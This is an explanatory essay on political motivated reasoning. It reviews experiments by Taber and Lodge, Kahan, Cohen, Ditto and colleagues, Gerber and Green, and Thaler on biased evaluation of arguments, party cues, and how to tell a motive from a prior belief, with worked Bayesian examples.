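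Students spent about 4 to 7 seconds longer reading arguments incongruent with their views than congruent ones. When they wrote down their thoughts, they mostly argued against the incongruent arguments and accepted the congruent ones without much criticism. Taber and Lodge took this as evidence of disconfirmation bias. A few seconds is enough time to think of an objection, but unfamiliar wording could also explain a difference of that size. The listed thoughts are better evidence, since unfamiliarity alone would not make most of a student's comments hostile.

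In the other task, students chose from 16 hidden arguments on a computer screen, each labelled only with the group that had made it, such as the National Rifle Association. They could open eight and take as long as they liked. The researchers again asked them to be even-handed, which, taken literally, meant opening about four from each side. Politically sophisticated students chose their own side's arguments 70 to 75% of the time, or about six of the eight.

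This fits the theory, but less partisan motives could also explain it. Students may have trusted the groups they agreed with and expected to learn more from them. They may also have thought they already knew what the National Rifle Association would say. Because the labels gave only the source, the students were choosing whom to read, and they could have preferred a familiar organisation without meaning to avoid its opponents' arguments.

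The same students spent more time on the other side's arguments in the rating task but avoided them on the information board. In the rating task, they had to score each argument, which gave them a reason to look for flaws in those they disliked. On the information board, they could leave those arguments unopened. People usually have that choice outside the laboratory, so they may put less effort into arguing against opposing views than the rating task suggests.

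### Reading a slope as polarization

Taber and Lodge expected biased rating to push attitudes apart even when both sides read the same balanced arguments. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why this could happen. Suppose the supporter and the opponent of the permit law start out 80% and 20% confident that it works, and both read one argument that it works and one that it does not. An unbiased reader would find the arguments equally strong, with likelihood ratios of 3 and ⅓. The supporter gives the argument for the law its full 3 but discounts the one against it to 1/1.5, so the supporter's odds go from 4 to 4 × 3 ÷ 1.5 = 8, or about 89%. The opponent discounts the argument for the law to 1.5 and gives the one against it its full ⅓, so the opponent's odds go from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.125, or about 11%. Both become more extreme, although neither ignored the other side's argument.

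Edwards and Smith called polarization a logical consequence of the prior attitude effect. But polarization follows only if people change their beliefs in proportion to their ratings of the arguments, and if the arguments are new to them.

To test whether attitudes had in fact moved apart, Taber and Lodge compared students' answers before and after each task by fitting a line:

attitude after = constant + slope × attitude before

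If the slope is 1, two students who were 10 points apart before the task are, on average, still 10 points apart afterwards. The gap shrinks if the slope is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. One of the slopes Taber and Lodge report was 1.268, so a 10-point gap grew to about 12.7 points. They found slopes above 1 mainly among students with strong attitudes and students who knew a lot about politics.

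A slope of 1.268 implies that the standard deviation of attitudes grew by at least 27%. When a line has only one predictor, its slope equals the correlation between the before and after answers multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations (after divided by before), and a correlation can't exceed 1. If the correlation was 0.9, the standard deviation grew by about 41%.

Ordinary noise in survey answers makes such a slope harder to find. Someone who gives an unusually extreme answer the first time will probably give a milder one the second time, even if nothing has changed their mind. Bardolph and Coulson (2018), in *The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence*, measured this with students who answered the same questions twice and read no arguments about the issue in between. Their answers moved towards the middle by 0.17 points for every point they had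 started away from it, which corresponds to a slope of 0.83. If noise affected Taber and Lodge's students as much, even a slope of 1 would mean that some of them had hardened their views.

But a slope above 1 does not require both sides to become more extreme. If supporters move from 70 to 80 on a 100-point scale while opponents stay at 30, the gap grows from 40 to 50 and the slope is 1.25. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the headline result suggests. In their table of polarization results, Taber and Lodge counted findings at the 0.10 level rather than the usual 0.05. At that level, about one in ten comparisons will appear significant when there is no real effect, and they made a separate comparison for each issue, task and subgroup. Later experiments have often found no polarization, and Bardolph and Coulson, citing work by Kahan and colleagues, already described it as relatively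 rare.

### How much the 2006 studies can bear

The prior attitude effect is the best supported of Taber and Lodge's results, since it appeared on both issues in both studies and was based on all the students' answers. The evidence for their claims about who is most biased is much weaker. A third of 126 students is only 42, and dividing those by side leaves perhaps 20 in each group, so a few unusual students can noticeably change a group's average. The expected differences between subgroups also appeared less regularly for gun control than for affirmative action. Later studies have produced conflicting results on whether political sophistication increases the bias at all.

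A larger problem is that the students held their attitudes before the study began. Ditto and Lopez could decide which participants' test strips meant bad news, but researchers can't randomly assign students to have cared about affirmative action for years. The ratings could therefore reflect what the students already believed rather than what they wanted to be true.

The same limitation applies to the theory that feelings come first. Taber and Lodge measured students' attitudes at the beginning and their judgements at the end, and inferred that an automatic feeling had operated in between. Their reaction-time experiments show that such feelings exist, but not that a feeling caused a particular student to give an argument 40 instead of 60. A student who had little feeling about gun control but had concluded, on reflection, that it does not work might have given the same ratings. Edwards and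 Smith's result on strong feelings is more relevant because they compared people with equally extreme opinions and similar knowledge, but they too only measured how strongly people felt and did not change it.

### Later studies of the same effect

Taber, Cann and Kucsova (2009), in *The Motivated Processing of Political Arguments*, repeated the 2006 studies with eight issues, some local and some national, and varied the format of the arguments. They again found that people could not set aside their prior beliefs, and that people with strong attitudes and people with more political knowledge were more biased. They also found polarization. The format made no difference, so the bias does not seem to depend on the style of argument used in 2006. Taber also worked on the 2006 studies, so this is not an independent check.

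No independent team appears to have repeated the 2006 studies in full, with the same issues, rating task and information board. Bardolph and Coulson came closest to repeating the rating task. They had 141 students at the University of California, San Diego, each read three arguments for and three against either animal testing or the death penalty. The arguments were paragraphs of about 120 words taken from debate websites, and the students rated the strength of each on a 100-point slider.

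Bardolph and Coulson found a clear prior attitude effect. Students at the supportive end of the scale rated arguments for the policy as stronger, and students at the opposing end did the reverse. Neither political sophistication nor knowledge of the topic made a difference to the bias. Once a student's prior opinion was known, how much the student cared about the issue did not help predict the bias either. People who cared more also tended to have more extreme opinions (the correlation was 0.53), so it is hard to tell which of the two mattered. In another part of their analysis, they report that students who were more emotionally involved were more biased. Their study therefore gives some evidence that feelings matter, but less than Edwards and Smith's, which separated feelings from extremity.

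Bardolph and Coulson also estimated each argument's quality, using its average rating from earlier groups of students whose opinions were about evenly divided. If earlier students had given an argument 65 on average and a new student gave it 90, the extra 25 points counted as bias. This standard is not truly objective, since a divided group can also be wrong about an argument, but it helps separate how much of a student's response came from the argument and how much from the student. The argument's quality and the student's bias both predicted how the students' attitudes changed, and quality was a slightly better predictor, so students who rated unfairly were still responding to good arguments.

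*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments, published in *Cognition*, in which people's prior beliefs about a political topic influenced their ratings of arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. This is compatible with Bardolph and Coulson's finding, because they were predicting changes in attitude, which need not follow the ratings.

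Palmer (2019), in *Driven to Extremes*, studied another issue, the legalization of marijuana, and also found that people processed arguments for and against it in a biased way. How much more extreme their attitudes became depended on how easily their prior beliefs came to mind, and on none of the other characteristics he examined. Taber and Lodge's theory gives some reason to expect this, since a feeling can influence a reader only if the text evokes it. The result fits less well with the special role they gave to political knowledge.

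A Spanish study, *Heart over mind* (Trucharte, Valiente, Vazquez and colleagues, 2025), found a similar slant in how people judge politicians. It analysed the answers of 891 voters, who read pairs of statements about what politicians had said and done during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one pair, the conservative leader Pablo Casado promised in March 2020 to be loyal to the government, then in September called for an investigation into how it had handled the pandemic. Participants rated how contradictory each pair was from 1 to 10, read an explanation that excused the politician, and rated it again. People on both the left and the right saw more contradiction in the behaviour of politicians from the opposing side.

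The excuses led both groups to see somewhat less contradiction. Trucharte and colleagues had expected people to be most willing to revise their judgement for politicians on their own side. But when the politicians were right-wing, left-leaning participants revised their ratings most. They had seen the most contradiction at first, so their ratings had the most room to fall. The study is not a replication of Taber and Lodge's, because its participants judged named politicians rather than arguments on an issue.

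### The same study with the opposite conclusion

In all the experiments with pro and con arguments, people compared different texts. Arguments for and against gun control cite different facts and have different weaknesses, and researchers can only try to make them equally good on average. Clark, Kerry and colleagues (2025), in *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, avoided this problem by using the same text with opposite conclusions. They asked people to judge summaries of scientific studies and randomly assigned them to one of two versions of each summary.

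One summary described a survey of 1,278 people who had read scientific findings that supported or contradicted their policy preferences. In one version, liberals were less willing than conservatives to change their minds when the evidence contradicted their preferences. For the other version, the researchers swapped the words "liberals" and "conservatives" and changed nothing else. Another summary reported that men make better mentors in one version and that women do in the other.

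Clark and colleagues studied criticisms that would let a reader dismiss a finding without engaging with it. In five experiments with 7,040 participants, people who read a morally offensive conclusion were more likely to say that the text was too confusing to understand and that nobody could answer such a question by collecting data. They were also more likely to agree with criticisms that conflict with each other, such as that the findings were preposterous and that they were old news, or that the researchers were unintelligent and that they were clever manipulators. Different readers may have favoured different complaints, so the averages do not by themselves show that any one person held two contradictory views.

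These complaints are useful because prior beliefs explain them less easily than they explain a low rating. Someone who has always found conservatives less open-minded has a reason to doubt a study that finds the opposite. But that belief gives them no reason to think that the sample is too small, when it was the same size in both versions, or that data cannot answer the question. Clark and colleagues therefore concluded that readers made these criticisms because they wanted to dismiss the finding. Confusion is a little harder to interpret, because people can find a sentence harder to follow when it says the opposite of what they expected.

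The results of their first experiment, which had 397 participants, were also more mixed than the overall conclusion suggests. People who found a conclusion offensive were much more likely to say that data could not settle the question, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.70. Offence was almost unrelated to confusion, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.10 for two of the summaries and −0.11 for the third. Participants took more offence at the version of the mentor summary that favoured men, and women who read that version took more offence than women who read the other one. But swapping "men" and "women" affected readers' other judgements by less than the researchers' own minimum for a small effect. The correlations alone do not establish that offence came first, since a reader who already thinks that data cannot answer a question may be offended that somebody claims to have answered it.

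## What political identity adds to prior opinion

Taber and Lodge sorted their students by their opinions on gun control or affirmative action. But people also belong to parties and other political groups, and may judge an argument by whether it helps their side. In *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan calls this identity-protective reasoning, in which people credit or dismiss evidence depending on whether it supports the prevailing position in a group that matters to their identity.

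Kahan explains this by what people stand to lose. Someone who is wrong about whether permit laws reduce shootings will almost never affect whether such a law passes, so the mistake does them very little harm. But if their friends, relatives and colleagues all think permit laws are useless, they may lose trust and respect by disagreeing. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2013), describes this as a stake in beliefs that are "protective of their status in groups". This stake gives people a reason to say what their group says, but they could do that without believing it. The claim that it also changes how they weigh evidence needs separate support.

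### Prior opinion, group position and the likelihood ratio

Kahan states the claim in terms of the likelihood ratio, the weight a person gives to new evidence, which should depend on the quality of that evidence. He distinguishes two errors. People may choose a ratio that fits what they already believe, which he calls confirmation bias, using the term more broadly than Taber and Lodge do. Or they may choose a ratio that fits their group's position. The results usually look alike because the group has also shaped what its members already believe. A researcher may therefore conclude that people rate evidence by their prior opinions when the group's position shaped both the opinions and the ratings.

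The table uses the permit law study again to show how confident three Republicans would be that the law works, assuming that their party opposes it and that biased readers mark the study's likelihood ratio down from 3 to 1.5.

| Republican reader | Before the study | Afterwards, if prior opinion causes the bias | Afterwards, if the party's position causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the law works | 80% | 92% | 86% |
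| Has no view | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Thinks the law does not work | 20% | 27% | 27% |

Most committed partisans resemble the reader in the bottom row, whose answers fit both explanations. The reader with no view is more informative, which is why Kahan is interested in new issues. If people can tell which conclusion suits their group, they should disagree about the evidence even when they have no opinion to defend. Kahan cites his group's research on nanotechnology. But someone who has never thought about nanotechnology may have firm beliefs about industry and regulation that could affect how they judge the evidence. *Analytic Thinking and Political Belief Updating* similarly criticizes experiments that focus on political identity, which tend to neglect people's more specific prior beliefs.

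### Kahan's experimental design

Kahan rejects experiments that use different texts for each side, as Taber and Lodge's rating task did. He prefers a design in which everyone judges the same evidence. The researchers randomly vary which side it appears to favour, then measure how much weight people give it. If people cared only about its quality, they would give it the same weight whichever side it appeared to favour.

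In one experiment of this kind by the Cultural Cognition Project, participants acted as jurors and watched a film of a protest. Everyone saw the same film, but the researchers told some participants that the protest was about abortion and others that it was about gay rights. Participants who opposed the protesters' cause were more likely to think that the protesters had intimidated onlookers. In another experiment, participants judged whether a reasoning test was a good measure of open-mindedness, and the researchers varied which side of the climate debate looked closed-minded on the test.

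This design removes differences between texts, but it cannot fully separate motives from prior beliefs. Someone who has seen anti-abortion protesters block the entrance to a clinic may expect the same behaviour in the film and interpret an ambiguous gesture that way. Kahan also doubts that many people define themselves as liberals or conservatives. He uses political outlook as a rough guide to the groups they really care about. Members of these groups also tend to share values, so a difference between liberals and conservatives could come from either the groups or the values.

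### The same welfare policy from a different party

Researchers can study political identity more directly by using party cues, meaning information about which party supports or opposes a policy. In 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* reported four experiments on students' attitudes to generous and strict welfare policies. According to *Why There Is Stalemate in Washington*, a blog post by the think tank NCPA, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one when they did not know which party supported each plan. When they did know, people on both sides followed their party, even if it backed the plan they would otherwise have liked less.

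Cohen found that the party's position affected students' support for a welfare policy far more than the policy's content or their own ideology did, even when they thought carefully. Prior opinions about welfare can't explain this result, because a liberal who accepts a strict plan is going against those opinions. The students denied that their party had influenced them, but thought it influenced other people, especially their opponents.

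In the last experiment, Cohen found that the party cue changed what students assumed the policy would do and what moral meaning they saw in it. A Democrat who hears that Democrats support a strict plan may suppose that it includes protections for poor families that the description left out. That could be a sensible inference from what the party usually does or a justification constructed to stay loyal. The students' denials that the cue had influenced them do not show which it was, since people can draw an inference without noticing.

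Voters also seem to follow their parties outside the laboratory. *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, by Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, examined two welfare reforms in Finland and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms by the party they supported. These voters may also have trusted the party's judgement rather than wanted to agree with it.

### Bias among liberals and conservatives

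If people show political bias to protect their standing in groups, there is no obvious reason why only liberals or only conservatives should do so. Another line of research predicts more bias among conservatives, who on average report a greater need for certainty and order. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tested these predictions by pooling 51 experiments with 18,815 participants in the United States.

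Ditto and colleagues included only experiments in which people on both sides judged almost identical information. Some researchers had varied its content, for example by reversing the result of a study on capital punishment, and others had varied its source, as Cohen did. Participants also had to judge the information itself, rather than just give their opinion on the issue. Ditto and colleagues left out Taber and Lodge's studies because the arguments for each side differed too much in content.

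The table gives the correlation between how favourably people judged the information and whether it suited their politics. Zero would mean no bias.

| | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Range expected for most individual studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.245 | 0.208 to 0.280 | 0.003 to 0.486 |
| Liberals | 0.235 | 0.192 to 0.276 | −0.038 to 0.508 |
| Conservatives | 0.255 | 0.205 to 0.304 | −0.059 to 0.569 |
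| Conservatives minus liberals, calculated within each study | 0.009 | −0.020 to 0.038 | −0.175 to 0.175 |

A correlation of 0.245 corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. If one person judged the version that suited their politics and another judged the version that did not, the first would give the higher rating about 64% of the time. The average correlation was 0.266 in published studies but only 0.139 in unpublished ones, so the published research probably makes the bias look larger than it is. The difference between liberals and conservatives was close to zero in both sets of studies.

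Liberals and conservatives can be equally biased on average and still differ on particular subjects. In a gun control experiment by MacCoun and Paletz, liberals favoured information that suited them (0.270), while conservatives favoured information that did not (−0.248). A small experiment by Lopez on capital punishment found the opposite pattern, with −0.310 for liberals and 0.526 for conservatives.

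The pooled results also give some indication of how much party cues matter. Experiments that varied the source found about as much bias (0.251) as those that varied the content (0.236). Among the party-cue experiments, Cohen's had a correlation of 0.696, the largest of all 51. With 79 students, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.80, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why it was so far above the average. A much larger experiment by Bullock, in which 1,633 people judged health care policy, found a correlation of 0.290. Party cues can clearly change people's judgements, but Cohen's experiments are a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

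In *False Equivalence* (2019), Jonathan Baron and John Jost disputed the main conclusion. They argued that researchers had chosen the topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between liberals and conservatives. They also denied that the results showed irrational bias, and thought it incoherent to discuss bias without standards of accuracy and consistency. In their view, other research suggests that liberals in current American politics more often have good habits of reasoning.

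In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto, Clark and colleagues replied that the experiments covered 16 topics, including abortion, immigration and global warming. Most of the researchers had not set out to compare the two sides, so they had little reason to favour either result. This reply answers the suspicion about the researchers' motives better than the objection about their topics. Researchers who look for topics on which liberals and conservatives have equal and opposite preferences may choose ones on which the two sides are also equally biased. Ditto and colleagues concede that they cannot show their list of topics to be representative, but doubt that anyone could draw up a list that is.

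Like Taber and Lodge, they take rationality to require that people weigh new evidence independently of what they already believe. They also described one of four typical results to each of 401 people, and over 90% of those who saw each result called it biased. This supports their use of the word "biased", but the public could be wrong about what is rational.

Ditto and colleagues' examples are more persuasive. It is hard to see how any belief about a candidate could justify counting the same mark on a ballot as a valid vote for one candidate and an invalid vote for another. But the ballot experiment they cite, with 100 participants, contributed a correlation of only 0.041 to their meta-analysis. Another of their examples has better support. In an experiment with 549 people, participants judged the same dirty campaign trick more harshly when the other party used it (a correlation of 0.194).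 Ditto and colleagues accept that following a trusted party on an unfamiliar policy can be reasonable, and this could explain Cohen's results.

Having accurate beliefs is different from being unbiased. If liberals and conservatives judge evidence equally fairly, but one side gets its news from more reliable sources, that side will have more accurate beliefs without being less biased. Showing that liberals are right more often would therefore not show that they reason better.

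Two political sides can show equal bias in an experiment without being equally prone to bias. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Proof of ideologically motivated reasoning*, Kahan argues that the protest experiment is strong evidence of symmetry, although he does not know whether the two sides cared equally about abortion and gay rights. If one side cared less but was just as biased, it would seem to be more easily biased. Ditto and colleagues say that a fair comparison has to give both sides similar motives, which is difficult to verify.

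### A direct test of the need for certainty

Guay and Johnston (2022), in *Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether a need for certainty makes people more biased. They ran two national survey experiments on abortion, gun control, immigration and the minimum wage. In the first, people had to draw a conclusion from a study's figures, for example by recognizing that 107 cases out of 128 is a higher proportion than 223 out of 298. In the second, they judged whether a study's sample was big enough and whether the study supported a causal claim.

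Both liberals and conservatives interpreted the figures more accurately, and rated the study more highly, when the result suited their politics. Guay and Johnston found little evidence that conservatives were more biased than liberals. Conservatives did report a greater need for certainty, but people who reported more of it were not consistently more biased. The two lines of research could therefore both be right, because the personality difference is real but does not seem to cause much political bias.

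Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023) independently re-analysed the data in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*. Democrats answered 43% of the test questions correctly and Republicans 44%, which eased their concern that one side might be worse at arithmetic. Changing the control variables made little difference, and the only mistake they found was in the codebook. Their work makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but because they used the same data, it doesn't show that a new experiment would give the same result.

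### Party, values or opinion on the issue

Guay and Johnston classified people separately by their position on the issue, their ideology and their party. In their re-analysis, Briggs and colleagues measured the bias found with each classification. In the table, the figures for reading the numbers show how many times higher the odds of a correct answer were when that answer suited the person's politics. The other two columns give differences in ratings, in approximate standard deviations.

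| How the researchers classified people | Reading the numbers | Judging the sample size | Judging the causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the issue | 1.85 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Ideology | 1.82 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Party | 1.62 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Party predicts bias, but no better than people's opinion on the issue does. The three estimates are too imprecise to rank, and they come from overlapping but different groups, since some people have an opinion on gun control but no party. In the United States, party and opinion are also so closely linked that measuring one partly measures the other.

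The link is looser in Germany, where people with similar values can choose among several parties. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, asked Germans to judge whether factual claims about climate and energy, or about migration and security, were true or false. Some correct answers suited the left and others the right. For example, one true claim was that an electric vehicle takes more energy to manufacture than one with a combustion engine, which suits the right. One false claim was that Germany emits much less carbon dioxide per person than China, and rejecting it suits the left.

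The researchers converted the share of correct answers on each kind of claim into a z-score and subtracted one from the other:

bias score = z(correct answers that suit the right) − z(correct answers that suit the left)

A score of zero means that someone does equally well on questions whose correct answers favor the left and questions whose correct answers favor the right. A positive score indicates a bias to the right. The invented reader in the earlier signal detection example gets 80% right when the correct answer is welcome and 60% when it is not. If this reader is on the right, their score is the difference between the z-scores of those percentages, 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59, which is the same as the gap between their two acceptance thresholds.

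Stolp and colleagues developed the test with 446 people and then gave it to 1,359 others. For the 1,005 they could place on a left-to-right scale of parties, they compared how well party and political values predicted the bias score. Party, added to age and sex, explained 28% of the variation, and adding values raised the total to 47%. When they entered values first, values explained 44% and party added only 2%. About 26% of the variation could therefore be attributed to either party or values, 18% to values alone and 2% to party alone.

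This looks like strong evidence against party identity as the main cause, but the questions about values that best predicted bias were close to opinions on the subjects of the test. They concerned sustainability and immigration, and included whether people worried about climate change and about more foreigners entering the country. General questions about solidarity and security predicted almost nothing once the researchers accounted for the other answers, though attachment to tradition did help. The study therefore suggests that opinions on an issue predict biased judgement much better than party does, but it provides less evidence about whether deeper values lie behind those opinions.

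The party measure was also rather crude, because it recorded where people's party stood but not how much belonging to it mattered to them, which is what Kahan's account is about. The researchers had also kept only claims on which left-wing and right-wing people in the first sample differed as expected, which built some connection with politics into the test. Finally, people had no new evidence to judge, so they may have answered from what they had previously read or heard, without any wish to protect their values or their party.

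A study of American court decisions also suggests that opinions on the issue matter. In *How People Reason About Stare Decisis*, Saks and Borgida (2026) asked 270 people to read about two Supreme Court decisions that overturned precedents and to rate the strength of the winning argument. For the abortion decision, *Dobbs*, 57% of conservatives and 12% of liberals called the argument very or extremely strong. For *Loper*, a less familiar decision about the powers of federal agencies, the figures were 39% and 27%. People's position on abortion was the strongest predictor of how they said they would have decided *Dobbs*, and the researchers detected no additional effect of general ideology. However, ideology overlapped so much with the other measures that a separate effect would have been hard to find. Participants also rated only the winning argument in each case, with no matched argument for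 the other side, so the ratings may reflect sincere disagreement about the Constitution as well as bias.

These studies compare people who already differ, so they could miss an effect that appears only when people feel that their group is under attack. Kim looked for such an effect in two survey experiments, reported in *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025). Partisans normally moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their side. But those randomly put in an adversarial frame of mind were more dismissive of unwelcome evidence, and the two sides disagreed more after considering the same information. Because they were chosen at random, these people probably had similar prior beliefs to the others. Hostility may have made them want to defend their party, or made them trust anything from the other side less.

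## Telling a motive from a prior belief

Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, illustrate the main objection to motivated reasoning with the example of a manager assessing an employee. The manager has reviewed the employee's work over the past year, spoken to a dozen colleagues and concluded that the employee is not doing a good job. Another colleague then says the employee is very capable. The manager has no particular reason to trust this colleague less than the others, but will probably decide that the colleague is a poor judge or saw an unusually good piece of work. The manager can think this without wanting the employee to be incompetent. Similarly, someone who only wants the truth about gun control will doubt an argument if they think its conclusion is false.

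A low rating for an incongruent argument could therefore come from a motive or a prior belief, a problem psychologists call observational equivalence. Many researchers had attributed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' views on climate change to directional goals. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019), the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that the findings fit equally well with people who want to be right but disagree about which evidence is credible. Someone who distrusts climate scientists has a reason to discount their reports, whether or not they would like the reports to be wrong. The difference matters for persuasion, because a person who only distrusts the source might accept the same evidence from someone else.

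The objection applies to much of the research on partisan bias. Jared Celniker, who worked on Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis of 51 experiments, concedes in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022) that many of those experiments cannot rule out prior beliefs as the explanation. The average correlation in the meta-analysis measures how much people favour their own side, and some unknown part of that comes from motives.

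Prior beliefs can make research that agrees with them seem sounder, even when people have little wish for those beliefs to be true. Gerber and Green cite an experiment in which Koehler invented scientific issues, gave people preconceptions about them and then asked how sound some research on those issues was. People rated the research as sounder when it agreed with their preconceptions, although they had little reason to care about an invented issue.

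### How a fair-minded reader comes to doubt a source

Suppose a website says that the permit law from the earlier example reduced shootings. Readers know that half of such websites are reliable and always tell the truth. The other half are unreliable and answer at random, as if by tossing a coin. The supporter thinks it 80% likely that the law worked, and the opponent thinks it 20% likely.

The supporter thinks the claim is true with probability 0.8, and so expects a reliable website to assert it with probability 0.8. An unreliable website would assert it with probability 0.5. A reliable website is therefore 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely to assert the claim, and the supporter's odds that this website is reliable rise from 1 to 1.6, a probability of 62%. For the opponent, the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so their trust in the website falls from 50% to 29%.

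Both readers nevertheless become more confident in the claim. A website of unknown reliability asserts a true claim with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and a false one with probability 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 for both readers, which raises the supporter's confidence from 80% to 92% and the opponent's from 20% to 43%. The table also shows the results if the website denies the claim.

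| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the website beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| Trust after it asserts that the law worked | 62% | 29% |
| Trust after it denies that the law worked | 29% | 62% |
| Belief that the law worked, beforehand | 80% | 20% |
| Belief after the assertion | 92% | 43% |
| Belief after the denial | 57% | 8% |

Each reader trusts the website 33 percentage points more when it agrees with them, even though neither has a directional goal. The difference in trust can also spread to other subjects. Suppose the website makes a claim on another subject that both readers initially consider 50% likely to be true. If they assume the website is as reliable on that subject as on guns, the supporter will consider the claim 81% likely and the opponent 64%. An observer might mistake this difference for loyalty to a political camp.

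People can also make a mistake that exaggerates the effect of their prior beliefs. After an assertion lowers their trust to 29%, the opponent might use that lower figure to decide how much weight to give the same assertion. They would then reach only 31% instead of 43%, because they had counted the same doubt twice. People can make this mistake without wanting to reach a particular conclusion, so an experiment that aims to detect a motive has to rule out errors like this as well as correct reasoning from different starting points.

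### Why Gerber and Green looked at changes in belief

Gerber and Green made a similar argument for beliefs about a quantity, such as how corrupt a politician is. If a person's uncertainty follows a normal curve, Bayes' rule gives

new estimate = old estimate + (report − old estimate) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

where σ₀² is the variance of the person's old estimate and σ₁² is the variance of the report. Gerber and Green count a report as unconvincing if, after taking it into account, the person still thinks the truth is unlikely to be as extreme as the report.

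Suppose two people are rating a politician's performance out of 100. One starts at 50 and the other at 35, and a newspaper then puts the figure at 30. If both people's prior beliefs and the newspaper's report have a variance of 100, each person moves halfway to the report, to 40 and 32.5. The person who started at 50 now sees an 8% chance that the true figure is 30 or lower, while the other sees a 36% chance. The first person finds the report much less convincing, even though their estimate moved four times as far.

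Gerber and Green conclude that ratings of evidence are a poor test of bias, and that researchers should look at how beliefs change. However, unchanged beliefs after reading contrary evidence are not enough to show motivated reasoning, as Kahan writes for the Cultural Cognition Project. Gerber and Green's test is whether Democrats and Republicans who are equally uncertain, and who trust a source equally beforehand, respond to it equally.

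Gerber and Green applied this idea to Gallup polls on presidents from 1953 to 1988. Democrats and Republicans always disagreed about the president, but their approval tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.77 between the yearly changes. Gerber and Green used the change in independents' approval to measure how good or bad the news was. For each unit of change among independents (in log odds), Democrats' approval changed by 1.09 units when the news suited their party and 0.97 when it did not. Republicans' approval changed by 1.11 units in both cases. If partisans had ignored bad news completely, the figures for bad news would have been zero.

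The polls rule out that extreme form of bias, but not a milder one. Gerber and Green had only 29 yearly changes, and the margin of error on the Democrats' figures is wide enough that Democrats could have given bad news only about 60% of the weight they gave good news. In *Beyond the Running Tally*, Bartels (2002) defended the older view that party loyalty distorts what people see. He argued that people who learn from the same events without bias should agree more over time. Gerber and Green's own formula supports him, since it moves the two people in the example from 15 points apart to 7.5.

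But approval also depends on what people want from a president, which can differ even when they agree about the facts. Gerber and Green compare this to a college canteen where half the students dislike Mexican food. Mixed reviews of the tacos would not show that anyone was biased. A test for bias would check whether both halves rated the tacos higher when a better cook made them.

Another approach is to compare people who have the same beliefs but different wishes. Liberman and Chaiken compared women who drank coffee with women who did not, choosing them so that both groups were about equally convinced beforehand that caffeine causes a breast disease. After reading a study that supported the link, both groups became more convinced, but the non-drinkers' beliefs changed more. The coffee drinkers' wish to defend their habit could explain this difference, but so could a difference in certainty,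 because people with the same best guess may be more or less sure of it. If the coffee drinkers were surer, their beliefs would have changed less even without such a wish. The non-drinkers also became more convinced after reading a study that disputed the link, which neither explanation predicts.

### A message that should say nothing about its source

In *The Fake News Effect* (2022), the economist Michael Thaler found a way to give each person news that their prior beliefs did not make more or less credible. He first asked people factual questions with numerical answers. For example, he told them that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, and asked for the figure in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. People gave their median guess, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

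They then received a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants did not know which source had sent it, and had to estimate the probability that it was True News. Accurate guesses and estimates improved their chance of a bonus.

If someone thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below their guess, they should expect True News and Fake News each to send "higher" half the time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message gives no information about its source. Likewise, a reader in the website example who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true would trust the website neither more nor less after reading it. Thaler in effect found such a claim for each participant on each question. People who stick too closely to their prior beliefs, or who give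 new evidence too little weight, should also treat "higher" and "lower" alike, because neither message contains evidence for them to misjudge.

A person with a directional goal may still trust one message more. Thaler adds a motive term to Bayes' rule:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × (m(true) − m(false))

The odds in the formula are the odds that the message came from True News. The function m measures how attractive the person finds the state of the world if the message is true, or if it is false, and φ measures how susceptible the person is to such wishes. When φ = 0, the formula is Bayes' rule. In the experiment, the log likelihood ratio is zero, so any difference in trust between the two messages should come from the last term. A Republican who would like violent crime to have risen under Obama should find "higher" more credible than "lower", and a Democrat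 should find the reverse.

Thaler recruited participants online in 2018 and analysed the answers of 897 people who preferred one party to the other. On average, they put the chance that a message came from True News at about 62% for congruent messages and 53% for incongruent ones, a difference of 9 percentage points (standard error 0.6). The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics, including climate change, racial discrimination and gun laws, and again in a preregistered replication a year later. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people seem to have trusted welcome messages too much and unwelcome ones too little.

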